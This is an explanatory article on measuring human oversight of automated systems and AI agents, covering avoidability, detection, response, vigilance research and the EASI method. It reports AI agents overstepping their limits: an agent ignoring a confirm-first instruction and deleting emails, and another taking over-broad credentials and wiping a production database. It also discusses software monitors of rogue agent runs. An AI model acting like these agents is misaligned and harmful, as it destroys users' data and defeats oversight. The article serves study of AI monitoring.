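# How effective is human monitoring of automated systems? Splitting it into avoidability, detection and response

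## The stages between a failure and a prevented harm

Human monitoring of an automated system means a person watches a machine or program work and can stop, correct or override it. Control rooms, cockpits and hospitals have relied on such people for decades. People now also monitor AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps instead of only producing text. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems.

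*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that draws on computer science, psychology and law, judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The simplest such measure is the monitor's effectiveness, the share of harms that monitoring prevents out of those that would occur with nobody watching. Analysts can rarely measure this directly, because serious failures are uncommon and nobody wants to run a plant unwatched for comparison, so they break it into stages and estimate each one.

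### An agent deletes the wrong records

Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email inbox and told it to confirm with her before acting. In February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, in which the software shortens its record of the conversation to save room. It then tried to delete her emails. In a post quoted by PC Gamer (2026), Yue wrote that she watched it happen and could not stop it from her phone. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and end the program there. Accounts of the damage differ. The database entry describes an attempt to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails in a summary labelled "AI generated".

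A person in Yue's position can prevent a harm only if it is avoidable, meaning that a competent, alert person with the power to act could still prevent it after the first observable sign. She also has to detect the failure, which means noticing it and recognising that it needs action. Finally, she has to respond in time, so that the right action takes effect while the harm can still be prevented. Yue's problem was in the response, because she saw the deletions and understood them, but her first action had no effect.

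In a worse incident two months later, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a small company called PocketOS with a single call to its cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. According to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026), developers had almost no chance to step in. Even an attentive person at the screen probably could not have prevented the deletion.

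The set-up was a large part of why no one could prevent the harm after the agent's mistake. The provider's system had no confirmation step for the deletion and kept the backups on the same storage volume, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. A person could have refused a confirmation request or restored the data from backups stored elsewhere. Whether the harm was avoidable also depends on which event the analyst counts as the first sign of failure. Before the deletion, the agent had run into a credentials problem and picked up an access token with far broader permissions than its task needed. If a person could have seen that step, there was an observable sign before the deletion, and the harm may have been avoidable.

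In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) turn this into explicit labels on recorded agent runs. For each harmful run, they mark the step at which the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. The available time is the number of steps from the first visible sign to that last chance to intervene. An AI model did the labelling, so the marks are estimates. They use the labels to train a software monitor that screens an agent's activity, leaving out every step after the harm can no longer be prevented. Their monitor checks each action before it executes, so by construction every harmful run in their data has a moment at which intervention would work. A person who sees actions only as they happen often has no chance to prevent the harm.

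### The identity, and when it is exact

The stages combine by multiplication:

effectiveness = P(avoidable) × P(detected, given avoidable) × P(timely response, given avoidable and detected)

The word "given" marks a conditional probability, the chance of one event among only those cases in which another has happened. In an invented example, 1,000 failures would each cause harm if nobody were watching, and the harm from 700 of them is avoidable. The person monitoring detects 420 of those 700 and responds in time to 210 of the 420. The rates are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so monitoring prevents 210 of the 1,000 harms.

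The identity always holds for rates of this kind because each count cancels against the next: 700/1,000 × 420/700 × 210/420 = 210/1,000. It holds however well the monitor performs, so it is not evidence of how effective monitoring is in practice.

Nobody has all three rates from the same 1,000 cases. An analyst might take detection from a laboratory study and response from drill records. Such sources usually give a marginal rate, which is the average success of one stage over all cases, whatever happened at the other stages. Putting marginal rates into the formula assumes that people detect avoidable failures as often as unavoidable ones, and respond equally well whichever failures they detect. The product will be too low if success at one stage tends to go with success at another, and too high if it tends to go with failure at another.

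Detection rates vary a good deal with the cases included. In the user study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but an analyst using a detection rate from such a study would need to specify which cases it covers.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-factor version of the identity for software monitors. Its dataset contains 9,429 recorded runs of coding agents, modelled on 127 incident patterns. Some of the runs are rogue, meaning that the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. Recall is the share of rogue runs in which the monitor raises an alert. The early intervention rate is the share of those detected runs in which the alert comes at the first rogue step or within three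 steps after it. Because the second rate counts only detected runs, multiplying the two gives exactly the share of all rogue runs that the monitor catches early. One monitor with 847 pattern-matching rules had a recall of 86% and an early intervention rate of 23%, so it caught about 20% of all rogue runs early.

A monitor that "detects" six in seven rogue runs catches only one in five at a useful moment, mostly because of false alarms rather than lateness. More than three-quarters of its alerts went off on harmless code before anything had gone wrong, and Felicia and colleagues rightly do not count a false alarm as prevention. However, their three-step window only approximates timeliness. It does not establish whether the harm was still preventable when the alert came, so the product they calculate has no term for avoidability and does not yet measure effectiveness.

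### Where an improvement counts most

Changing one rate at a time in the invented example gives the following.

| Change | Calculation | Harms prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 210 |
| Avoidability up by 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 240 |
| Detection up by 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 245 |
| Timely response up by 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 252 |
| Perfect detection | 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 | 350 |
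| Perfect detection and perfect response | 0.7 × 1 × 1 | 700 |

Avoidability caps the number of harms this monitor can prevent at 700. More training, staffing or alertness cannot raise that limit, because the other 300 harms happen before anyone could intervene. With perfect detection but no other improvement, the monitor would prevent only 350, so a better alarm may not be enough to fix weak oversight.

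Engineering changes are the main way to raise avoidability. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists reversibility among the factors that decide how much failure detection an agent needs. It classes deleting or overwriting data as irreversible and work in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, as reversible. Making an irreversible action reversible, for example by delaying when a deletion becomes final or keeping a separate backup, raises avoidability because it gives the person more time to intervene, without requiring more of them.

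The table also shows that the same absolute increase in a rate raises effectiveness most at the weakest stage. The gain equals the increase times the product of the other two rates, and that product is largest when the smallest rate is left out. Adding 0.1 to the rate raises effectiveness by 0.03 for avoidability, 0.035 for detection and 0.042 for response. By contrast, a 10% relative improvement at any stage raises effectiveness by 10%. The arithmetic doesn't show what an improvement would require. Raising response from 0.5 to 0.6 might take a working stop button or a second shift of staff.

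The table also holds the other rates fixed, but an alarm that raises the detection rate may lower the response rate, because the detections it adds may mostly come late, with little time left to respond.

### Splitting the stages further

Detection and response each involve several steps that can fail separately, and an analyst who wants to fix a monitoring arrangement needs to know which ones are failing. The next table follows the 700 avoidable harms through six smaller steps, again with invented figures.

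| Step | Harms still on course for prevention | How it fails in the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| The sign reaches the person's screen | 630 of 700 | A log records the deletions, but the screen shows only a progress bar |
| The person notices it | 504 of 630 | She is reading something else |
| She understands that it needs action | 420 of 504 | She takes the deletions for the clean-up she asked for |
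| She decides to intervene | 378 of 420 | She waits to see whether the agent corrects itself |
| She acts | 315 of 378 | She lacks the permission, or cannot find the control |
| The action works in time | 210 of 315 | The stop command has no effect |

The rows down to understanding multiply to 0.6 and the remaining rows multiply to 0.5, so the answer is still 210. A harm is unavoidable if no sign of the failure appears anywhere before the damage is done, because watching could not have helped. If a sign exists in a log the person cannot see, the harm was still avoidable and detection failed.

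Published schemes divide these stages slightly differently. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the right information is available, whether the overseers detect it and interpret it correctly, whether they are able to act (which includes having the authority, skill and willingness), and whether an intervention is feasible in the situation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which estimates how often plant operators fail at a needed action, separates detection, understanding, decision-making and execution. It also adds coordination between teams, which matters when the person who sees the problem is not the person who can stop it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), an older guide, rates four conditions instead of steps: how long the AI component takes to have a significant effect, how observable its inner state is, how many hours a day someone attends to it, and how easily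 an operator can correct it. The first condition mostly affects avoidability, the second and third affect detection, and the fourth affects response.

The last step is the easiest to forget, because an organisation can point to a stop control without having tested it under load. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and Yue's phone is a fair example.

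A finer split can mislead too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the sequence detect, understand, decide, intervene, but notes that these stages may overlap and that intervention need not wait for a complete explanation. Someone can halt an agent on a bad feeling and work out the cause afterwards. An estimate that requires the person to understand the cause first will miss every harm people prevent this way, so "understand" should mean only recognising a need to act. Adding steps can also lower the estimate without any new evidence. An analyst with no data who assigns each step a probability of 0.9 gets 0.53 from six steps and 0.43 from eight.

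### Harms of unequal size

So far each harm has counted equally. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 failures would each destroy 10 records and the other 100 would each destroy 1,000, for a total of 109,000 records. A monitor that prevents 205 of the small harms and 5 of the large ones is 21% effective by count, but saves only 7,050 records, or 6.5%. A monitor that prevents 150 small harms and 60 large ones is also 21% effective by count, but saves 56% of the records. The weighted measure divides the harm that monitoring prevented by the harm that would have occurred without it. Gaube and colleagues include severity as well as likelihood in their definition of effectiveness, and for most purposes the weighted figure is more useful. Calculating it takes more data, because an analyst needs separate stage rates for small and large harms.

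Weighting also accounts for partial prevention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that stopping the source late may prevent further damage but leave the earlier damage in place. An all-or-nothing count cannot record such a case. Felicia and colleagues use a similar measure, the fraction of a rogue run's remaining text and commands that a timely alert keeps from executing. It tracks the volume of activity, which may have little to do with the damage, since one short command can wipe a database.

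TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* (September 2026) describes an incident in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted a developer's files. At an even pace, that is about 466 files per second. If each file counts as a separate harm and a ready and competent person would need 10 seconds to stop the agent, the first 4,700 or so losses are unavoidable and avoidability is 0.90. If the actual person stops it after 60 seconds, about 20,000 files survive, or 0.46 of the avoidable losses. Effectiveness is 0.90 × 0.46, or about 0.42. The 10 and 60 seconds are both assumptions.

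### Counting lack of time once

Time properly enters that calculation twice, because the first 10 seconds limit what anybody could have saved and the next 50 are this person's delay. Avoidability is whether anyone could have prevented the harm, while timeliness is whether this person did. To keep the two separate, an analyst has to fix the assumptions about "anyone", including where that person stands and what equipment is at hand. In Yue's case, the agent could be stopped from the host machine, so by the definition above the harm was avoidable and the loss is counted under response. An analyst who assumed the person had only a phone would call the same harm unavoidable. The product is the same under either assumption, provided the analyst keeps to it throughout, but the numbers would suggest a different remedy.

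IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's method for estimating operator error, treats running out of time separately from other failures. It gives the probability that a human action fails as 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). Pc is the probability of a failure in detection, understanding, decision, execution or coordination, assuming there is enough time. Pt is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available. If Pc is 0.1 and Pt is 0.2, the action fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Feeling rushed can still raise Pc, because it leads operators to make more mistakes.

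The three-stage formula makes it easy to count unavoidable harms twice. Suppose the person monitoring the system detects 60% of the 1,000 failures, whether or not the harm is avoidable. Of the 600 she detects, 420 are avoidable and 180 are not, and she prevents 210 harms. An analyst working from the incident log might divide 210 by 600 to get a response rate of 0.35, then multiply 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.35 to get 0.147. The true figure is 0.21. The estimate misses 63 prevented harms per 1,000 failures because the unavoidable cases lower both avoidability and the response rate. The analyst can correct this by calculating the response rate over the 420 avoidable detections, or by dropping avoidability from the formula and multiplying 0.6 by 0.35.

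## Detection: from wartime radar watches to supervising reliable automation

The 60% detection rate in the worked example was an assumption. Psychologists began measuring such rates during the Second World War, when British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. On each long flight, an observer watched a radar screen for the small blip produced by a submarine. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book, observers missed more of these blips the longer they had been on watch, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated the problem in the laboratory.

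### The clock test

*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes Mackworth's Clock Test, in which a 6-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface one step per second. Participants had to report when the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 movements. They didn't have to diagnose a fault or bring a machine under control, so the test measured detection separately from response.

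Detection accuracy declined by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Participants who kept watch while waiting for a telephone call did worse overall, but improved sharply after the call came at the one-hour mark and urged them to try harder. Warning participants to expect more signals while a simulated aircraft crossed a "danger zone" had no effect.

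Shalev concludes that people lack the capacity to maintain performance over long periods. That seems too strong, because people who improve after one phone call can't have lost the ability to see the skips.

The size of the decline is also less certain than its reputation suggests. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 vigilance studies and found that the loss was small for stationary signals and had essentially levelled off after about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving displays like the clock, which he put down to tired eyes. He also concluded that none of the available studies really met his standards. Most didn't establish how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, and participants usually had little practice.

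*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, the detection rate falls from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it falls from about 67% and 72% to slightly above 50%. The starting rates differ between laboratories by about as much as detection declines during a watch, so an analyst can't get a detection rate from the general finding that people get worse and has to take one from a task much like the one in question.

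Some conditions make the decline worse. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, lists signals that are brief, faint, rare or simple. *Vigilance and Target Detection* adds a fast stream of harmless events, which lowers detection even when the proportion of signals in the stream stays the same. A person reviewing an AI agent's log of routine actions faces several of these conditions at once. The evidence on complicated displays is mixed. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. Other experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources found little or no decline over several hours, although participants missed signals throughout.

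### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Early vigilance studies mostly counted how many signals people detected. From the 1960s, researchers also counted how often people reported a signal that wasn't there, and used signal detection theory to interpret the two counts.

Signal detection theory assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence that something is wrong. Harmful events usually give more evidence than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap. The observer raises an alarm whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. An alarm is a hit if the event is harmful and a false alarm if it is harmless. Silence is a miss if the event is harmful and a correct rejection if it is harmless. The hit rate is the share of harmful events that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for harmless events.

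Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in standard deviations. If both are normal curves with the same spread, it equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged. A person who raises an alarm at every event has a perfect hit rate, but their alarms are useless because they don't distinguish signals from other events.

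We need the false-alarm rate to interpret a drop in the hit rate during a watch. Suppose someone starts with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, which gives a d′ of 2.7, and an hour later the hit rate is 0.75. If the false-alarm rate is still 0.05, d′ has fallen to 2.3 and the person has become worse at telling harmful events from harmless ones. If the false-alarm rate has fallen to about 0.02, d′ is still 2.7 and the person now wants more evidence before reporting.

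Researchers still disagree about whether the decline in detection comes from lower sensitivity or from people becoming stricter about what they report as a signal. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1977 survey by John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, which found that people consistently became stricter over time and that sensitivity often didn't change. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in the great majority of the 138 experimental conditions it covered. *The vigilance decrement* is cautious about such losses, partly because participants in many studies raise so few false alarms that estimates of d′, the theory's measure of sensitivity, are unreliable. Teichner had refused to apply the theory to vigilance data partly for this reason.

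A simpler explanation is that people stop paying attention for a while. Someone who looks away or daydreams produces neither hits nor false alarms, and in the data this is hard to tell from a stricter threshold combined with lower sensitivity. Such lapses would also fit the effect of Mackworth's phone call. The best way to improve monitoring depends on the cause, since new instructions about when to report might correct an overly strict threshold but would do little for someone who isn't looking.

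### Ten harmful actions among 10,000

False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions (its hit rate) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). It raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones (9,990 × 0.01), so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

In the next table, this monitor's sensitivity stays fixed at a d′ of 3.6 and only the threshold changes. The last column assumes that a person has time to check 50 alarms and picks them at random.

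| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Harmful actions the person reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.001 | 0.70 | 7 | 10 | 41% | 7 |
| Middle | 0.01 | 0.90 | 9 | 100 | 8% | 4.1 |
| Lax | 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 999 | 1% | 0.5 |

The lax monitor has the best hit rate but is nearly useless to this person. The strict one misses three in ten harmful actions, but the person can check everything it flags.

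Gawron gives the theory's formula for the best threshold:

best threshold = [P(harmless) ÷ P(harmful)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The threshold here is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence must be if the action is harmful than if it is harmless. In the example, the first bracket of the formula is 999. The middle threshold in the table is a ratio of about 6.6, so it is the best choice if about 150 times as much is at stake on a harmful action as on a harmless one. The strict threshold is best if about 10 times as much is at stake, and the lax one if about 6,600 times as much is. The formula treats the loss from each error as fixed, but a person with too little time loses more with each extra false alarm, because it takes the place of a check that might have found a harmful action.

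False alarms can also change how people respond to alarms they have time to act on. Gawron cites a 1979 study by Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone in which irrelevant signals greatly increased the time people took to detect real ones. *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle* (DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki, 2020), an unpublished paper on drivers of partly automated cars, argues that frequent false notifications lead drivers to ignore notifications altogether. It adds that designers could tolerate many false notifications if they found a kind that stayed effective when repeated. However, Gawron also mentions a study of traffic-incident detection in which high rates of both false alarms and hits, together with quick detection, improved operators' performance.

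In the three-stage formula, the response rate therefore depends on the false-alarm rate. An analyst who takes the response rate from drills in which every alarm is real will probably overestimate it for a control room where only one alarm in twelve is real. The analyst also has to decide which stage neglected alarms belong to. If an alarm comes from a program that nobody opens, detection has failed, because the person never noticed the problem. If the person reads the alarm, recognises that it needs action and then puts it off, the failure is in the response.

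### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) applied the vigilance findings to industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for failures and take over when one happens. Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, and someone has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. The operator is unlikely to notice, because people don't monitor equipment closely after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

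Her second argument applies even when the operator is neither tired nor bored. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly. If the controller decides faster and takes more factors into account than the operator can, the operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

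Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. The controller compensates for each small deviation, so the operator sees steady readings until the fault is too large for the controller to correct. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". This compensation also affects avoidability, because the first observable sign appears closer to the point where nobody can prevent the harm.

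Bainbridge called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible", a stronger claim than the vigilance data support. In the three laboratories, people still detected at least half of the signals at the end of the watch. A monitor who detects half of all failures is inadequate for a reactor but may be well worth having elsewhere.

Ten years later, experimenters tested for automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it seems dependable. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults use a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Each 10-minute block had 16 malfunctions, and participants had to detect and correct any that the program missed. For some participants, the program corrected the same number in every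 block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

The two groups did about equally well in the first block, but the group with varying reliability detected significantly more of the program's failures in all 11 blocks that followed. Its detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. The experimenters then switched the program off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved, but still didn't reach the other group's level.

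This experiment found that monitoring depended on whether the automation's reliability changed. It did not show that more reliable automation makes people worse monitors, although people often cite it as evidence of that. Within the constant group, participants whose program caught 87.5% of malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose program caught 56.25%. With 24 people divided among four arrangements, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the level of reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues also did not test the reliability of 99% or more that people might expect from a mature system.

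Detection also depended on whether people had other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report that people with other tasks became substantially worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes if the program's reliability stayed constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. This result is more hopeful than Bainbridge's argument would suggest, though few people are employed only to monitor.

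Vigilance research provides better evidence that rare failures are harder to detect, because experimenters can vary how often signals occur. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect a larger share of signals, and detect them faster, when signals are more frequent. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of trials containing a target from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common. People who expect few failures seem to require more evidence before they report one, which is sensible when failures are rare but means they miss more of those that occur.

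Experience doesn't seem to fix this. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice can't overcome it. Training with frequent signals has had mixed effects. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people trained this way later detect more signals, even when signals are rare. Gawron reports that detection declines more steeply during a watch among newly trained operators, who have seen many signals in a short time, and that using fewer signals in training reduces the decline. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns the overall level of detection and the second how fast it declines.

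An organisation could instead plant test failures among the real work. This makes failures less rare and gives an estimate of the detection rate. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because the operator would stop trusting it. If the planted failures make the person more alert, the estimate would also be somewhat too high for normal operation without them.

### A better machine and a lower detection rate

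The detection rate therefore depends on the machine as well as the person watching it, and it can fall when the machine improves. Suppose engineers cut the 1,000 failures in the earlier example to 500, and detection falls from 0.6 to 0.45 because failures are rarer. Effectiveness then falls from 0.21 to about 0.16 (0.7 × 0.45 × 0.5). The number of unprevented harms still falls, from 790 to about 421, but an analyst who assumed detection had stayed at 0.6 would have predicted 395.

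The better machine is clearly worth having in this case, and the same is often true of real machines. In the flight simulation, the program that caught 14 of 16 malfunctions would leave two uncorrected if nobody watched it. A person monitoring the weaker program would have to detect 5 of the 7 it missed, or 71%, to match that.

Making automation more reliable can increase harm where people had been catching nearly everything. The number of harms that get through is failures × (1 − effectiveness). If monitoring prevents 900 of 1,000 harms, 100 get through. If engineers halve the failures but effectiveness drops from 0.9 to 0.75, 500 × 0.25, or 125, get through. Halving the failures increases harm whenever it more than doubles the share of harms that get past the monitor. This is a concern in settings that rely heavily on people, but it is not a general argument against reliable machines.

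### When reliability declines silently

A machine can also become less reliable without any single event that reveals the change. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. In each of 12 scenarios, they first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 items. They then checked its outputs on 100 more and pressed a "Failure" button if they judged that its overall reliability had dropped. The aid's reliability started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without notice.

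The figures below give the chance that a participant of average readiness to report had pressed the button by a given item. They are calculated from the published coefficients of the study's fitted curves.

| Starting reliability | Items seen | Reported with no drop | Reported with a 5-point drop | Reported with a 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 75% | 100 | 31% | 68% | 91% |
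| 90% | 20 | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 90% | 100 | 9% | 55% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues summarise each curve by the drop at which half of people would have reported a failure. After 100 items this was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. After 20 items it was about 18 and 16 points, but both figures are extrapolations well outside the tested range. The researchers interpret the difference after 100 items as a sign that high initial reliability leads people to dismiss early errors as chance.

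This may be right, but the no-drop column complicates it. After 100 items, the chance that a participant had reported a failure was 31% for an unchanged 75% aid and 9% for an unchanged 90% aid. With a 10-point drop, the chance was slightly higher for the 90% aid. People were therefore better at telling a 10-point drop from no drop with the 90% aid, probably because its errors doubled from 10% to 20%, while the other aid's rose only from 25% to 35%. They also needed more evidence before reporting a failure in the 90% aid, which mainly made them miss small drops.

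Detection improves with time here, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Mackworth. Evidence of a gradual loss of reliability accumulates, whereas a skipped step is gone in a second. The measure also counts anyone who has ever pressed the button, so it can't decline during a watch even if attention does. Participants knew to look for a drop in reliability, but people using such an aid at work may not.

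The time available limits how long a person can watch before reporting a problem. If a 10-point drop does irreparable damage within 20 items, a person has a 14% chance of reporting it by then, but would very probably report it by the hundredth item. An analyst can count the later reports as missed detections or as late responses, but should not count them as both.

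## Response in time: security analysis from 1977

Security analysts have long been able to calculate how late an alarm can come and still be useful. In the 1970s Sandia Laboratories, a US government research centre, studied how to protect nuclear facilities against theft and sabotage. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a method for calculating the probability that guards can respond in time to interrupt an intruder who is working through a series of tasks.

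The failure here is an intrusion rather than a machine fault, and sensors do much of the detecting. The same calculation would work for a person supervising a machine, because it uses only the chance of detection at each point, the time remaining from that point and the response time. EASI was simple enough to run on a pocket calculator. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) sets out the mathematics for the NRC and works through an example.

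### The formulas

An alarm, in EASI, means that the guards know about the intrusion. A sensor has to detect the intruder and the message has to get through:

P(alarm) = P(detection) × P(communication)

Interruption also requires the guards to arrive before the intruder finishes:

P(interruption) = P(response arrives in time, given alarm) × P(alarm)

EASI finds the conditional probability by subtracting the response time from the time the intruder still needs. The guards arrive in time if this margin is above zero. Both times vary from case to case, and EASI assumes that they are independent and normally distributed. The margin is then normally distributed too. Its mean is the mean remaining time minus the mean response time, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances.

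The chance of arriving in time therefore depends only on r, the mean margin divided by its standard deviation. The calculator program approximates this chance as exp(1.7r) ÷ (1 + exp(1.7r)). The chance is about 0.15 when r is −1, 0.5 when r is 0 and about 0.85 when r is 1.

With several sensors, the first alarm is the one that counts. Write A for the chance of an alarm at a sensor and R for the chance that a response to that alarm arrives in time. For three sensors:

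P(interruption) = A₁R₁ + (1 − A₁)A₂R₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)A₃R₃

Each term is the chance that all earlier sensors failed to raise an alarm, this one succeeded, and the guards still had time.

### Alarms that come too late

In Bennett and Sasser's example, an intruder needs 10.6 minutes on average to reach and sabotage a component. A television camera covers the open ground, and an outer and an inner door have sensors. Communication succeeds 90% of the time. The response takes 4 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 minutes.

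| Sensor | P(detection) | P(alarm) | Mean time remaining | Mean margin | P(response in time) | Adds to P(interruption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.3 | 0.27 | 7.6 min | +3.6 min | about 1 | 0.270 |
| Outer door | 0.97 | 0.873 | 3.6 min | −0.4 min | 0.128 | 0.082 |
| Inner door | 0.97 | 0.873 | 0.1 min | −3.9 min | about 0 | 0.000 |

At the outer door, the variance of the remaining time is 0.1004 and that of the response time is 0.0256. Together they give a standard deviation of 0.355 minutes, so the ratio is −0.4 ÷ 0.355 = −1.13 and the chance of arriving in time is 0.128. The door sensor matters only if the camera raised no alarm, so it adds 0.73 × 0.873 × 0.128 = 0.082. The total probability of interruption is 0.352.

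By the same figures, the guards receive at least one alarm in 98.8% of intrusions (1 − 0.73 × 0.127 × 0.127), but nearly two-thirds of the time that alarm comes too late.

Under the three-stage formula, almost every harm in this example is avoidable, because a competent person who noticed the intruder on camera would have 7.6 minutes for a 4-minute response. The detection rate of 0.988 alone would make the arrangement look nearly perfect, but the rate of timely response is only 0.352 ÷ 0.988, or 0.356.

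Bennett and Sasser then changed one input at a time. Raising the camera's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the probability of interruption from 0.352 to 0.751. With the camera back at 0.3, cutting the response time from 4 minutes to 2 increased the probability of interruption to 0.907. Making both door sensors perfect would raise it only to 0.354.

The order of the sensors matters just as much. If the camera detected 97% of intruders and the outer-door sensor 30%, the guards would still receive an alarm in 98.8% of cases, but the probability of interruption would be 0.877. To estimate effectiveness, the analyst therefore needs to know both the overall detection rate and how much time remains when detection happens.

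### The last useful moment for detection

*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), Sandia teaching material from the International Training Course, defines the critical detection point as the last detection point that leaves enough time for a response. In the course's simplified version of EASI, which uses fixed times, the probability of interruption is the probability of detecting the intruder at or before that point.

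In the 1978 example the camera is the critical detection point, so the fixed-time version gives 0.27 if communication still succeeds 90% of the time. EASI gives 0.352 because detection at the outer door comes only 24 seconds too late on average, and some intruders are slow enough for the guards to catch them. The next table compares the two versions for other response times, with everything else in the example unchanged.

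| Mean response time | P(interruption), fixed times | P(interruption), EASI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 min | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 3.5 min | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 3 min | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 2 min | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 min | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A faster response helps a great deal when it makes another detection point useful, but otherwise it hardly helps. Cutting the response time from 4 minutes to 3 adds 0.52, while cutting it from 2 minutes to 1 adds almost nothing, because the inner-door sensor leaves only six seconds to respond. The fixed-time version is adequate when margins are large but can be badly wrong near the deadline.

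Since only the margin matters, adding time to the intruder's remaining tasks helps as much as speeding up the response by the same amount. Two more minutes between the doors would also raise the probability of interruption to 0.907. Extra time before the first sensor doesn't help, because nobody is responding yet. The intruder in the example spends three minutes on tasks before the camera can detect anything, and the probability would still be 0.352 if those tasks took an hour. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likewise states in its handbook on physical protection that only delay after the first detection helps the response.

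### The person who judges the alarm

A sensor signal alone does not amount to detection. The IAEA regards detection as complete only when a person has assessed the alarm and found it genuine. The International Training Course accordingly splits the detection probability into three factors:

P(detection) = P(sensor reacts) × P(signal arrives) × P(correct assessment)

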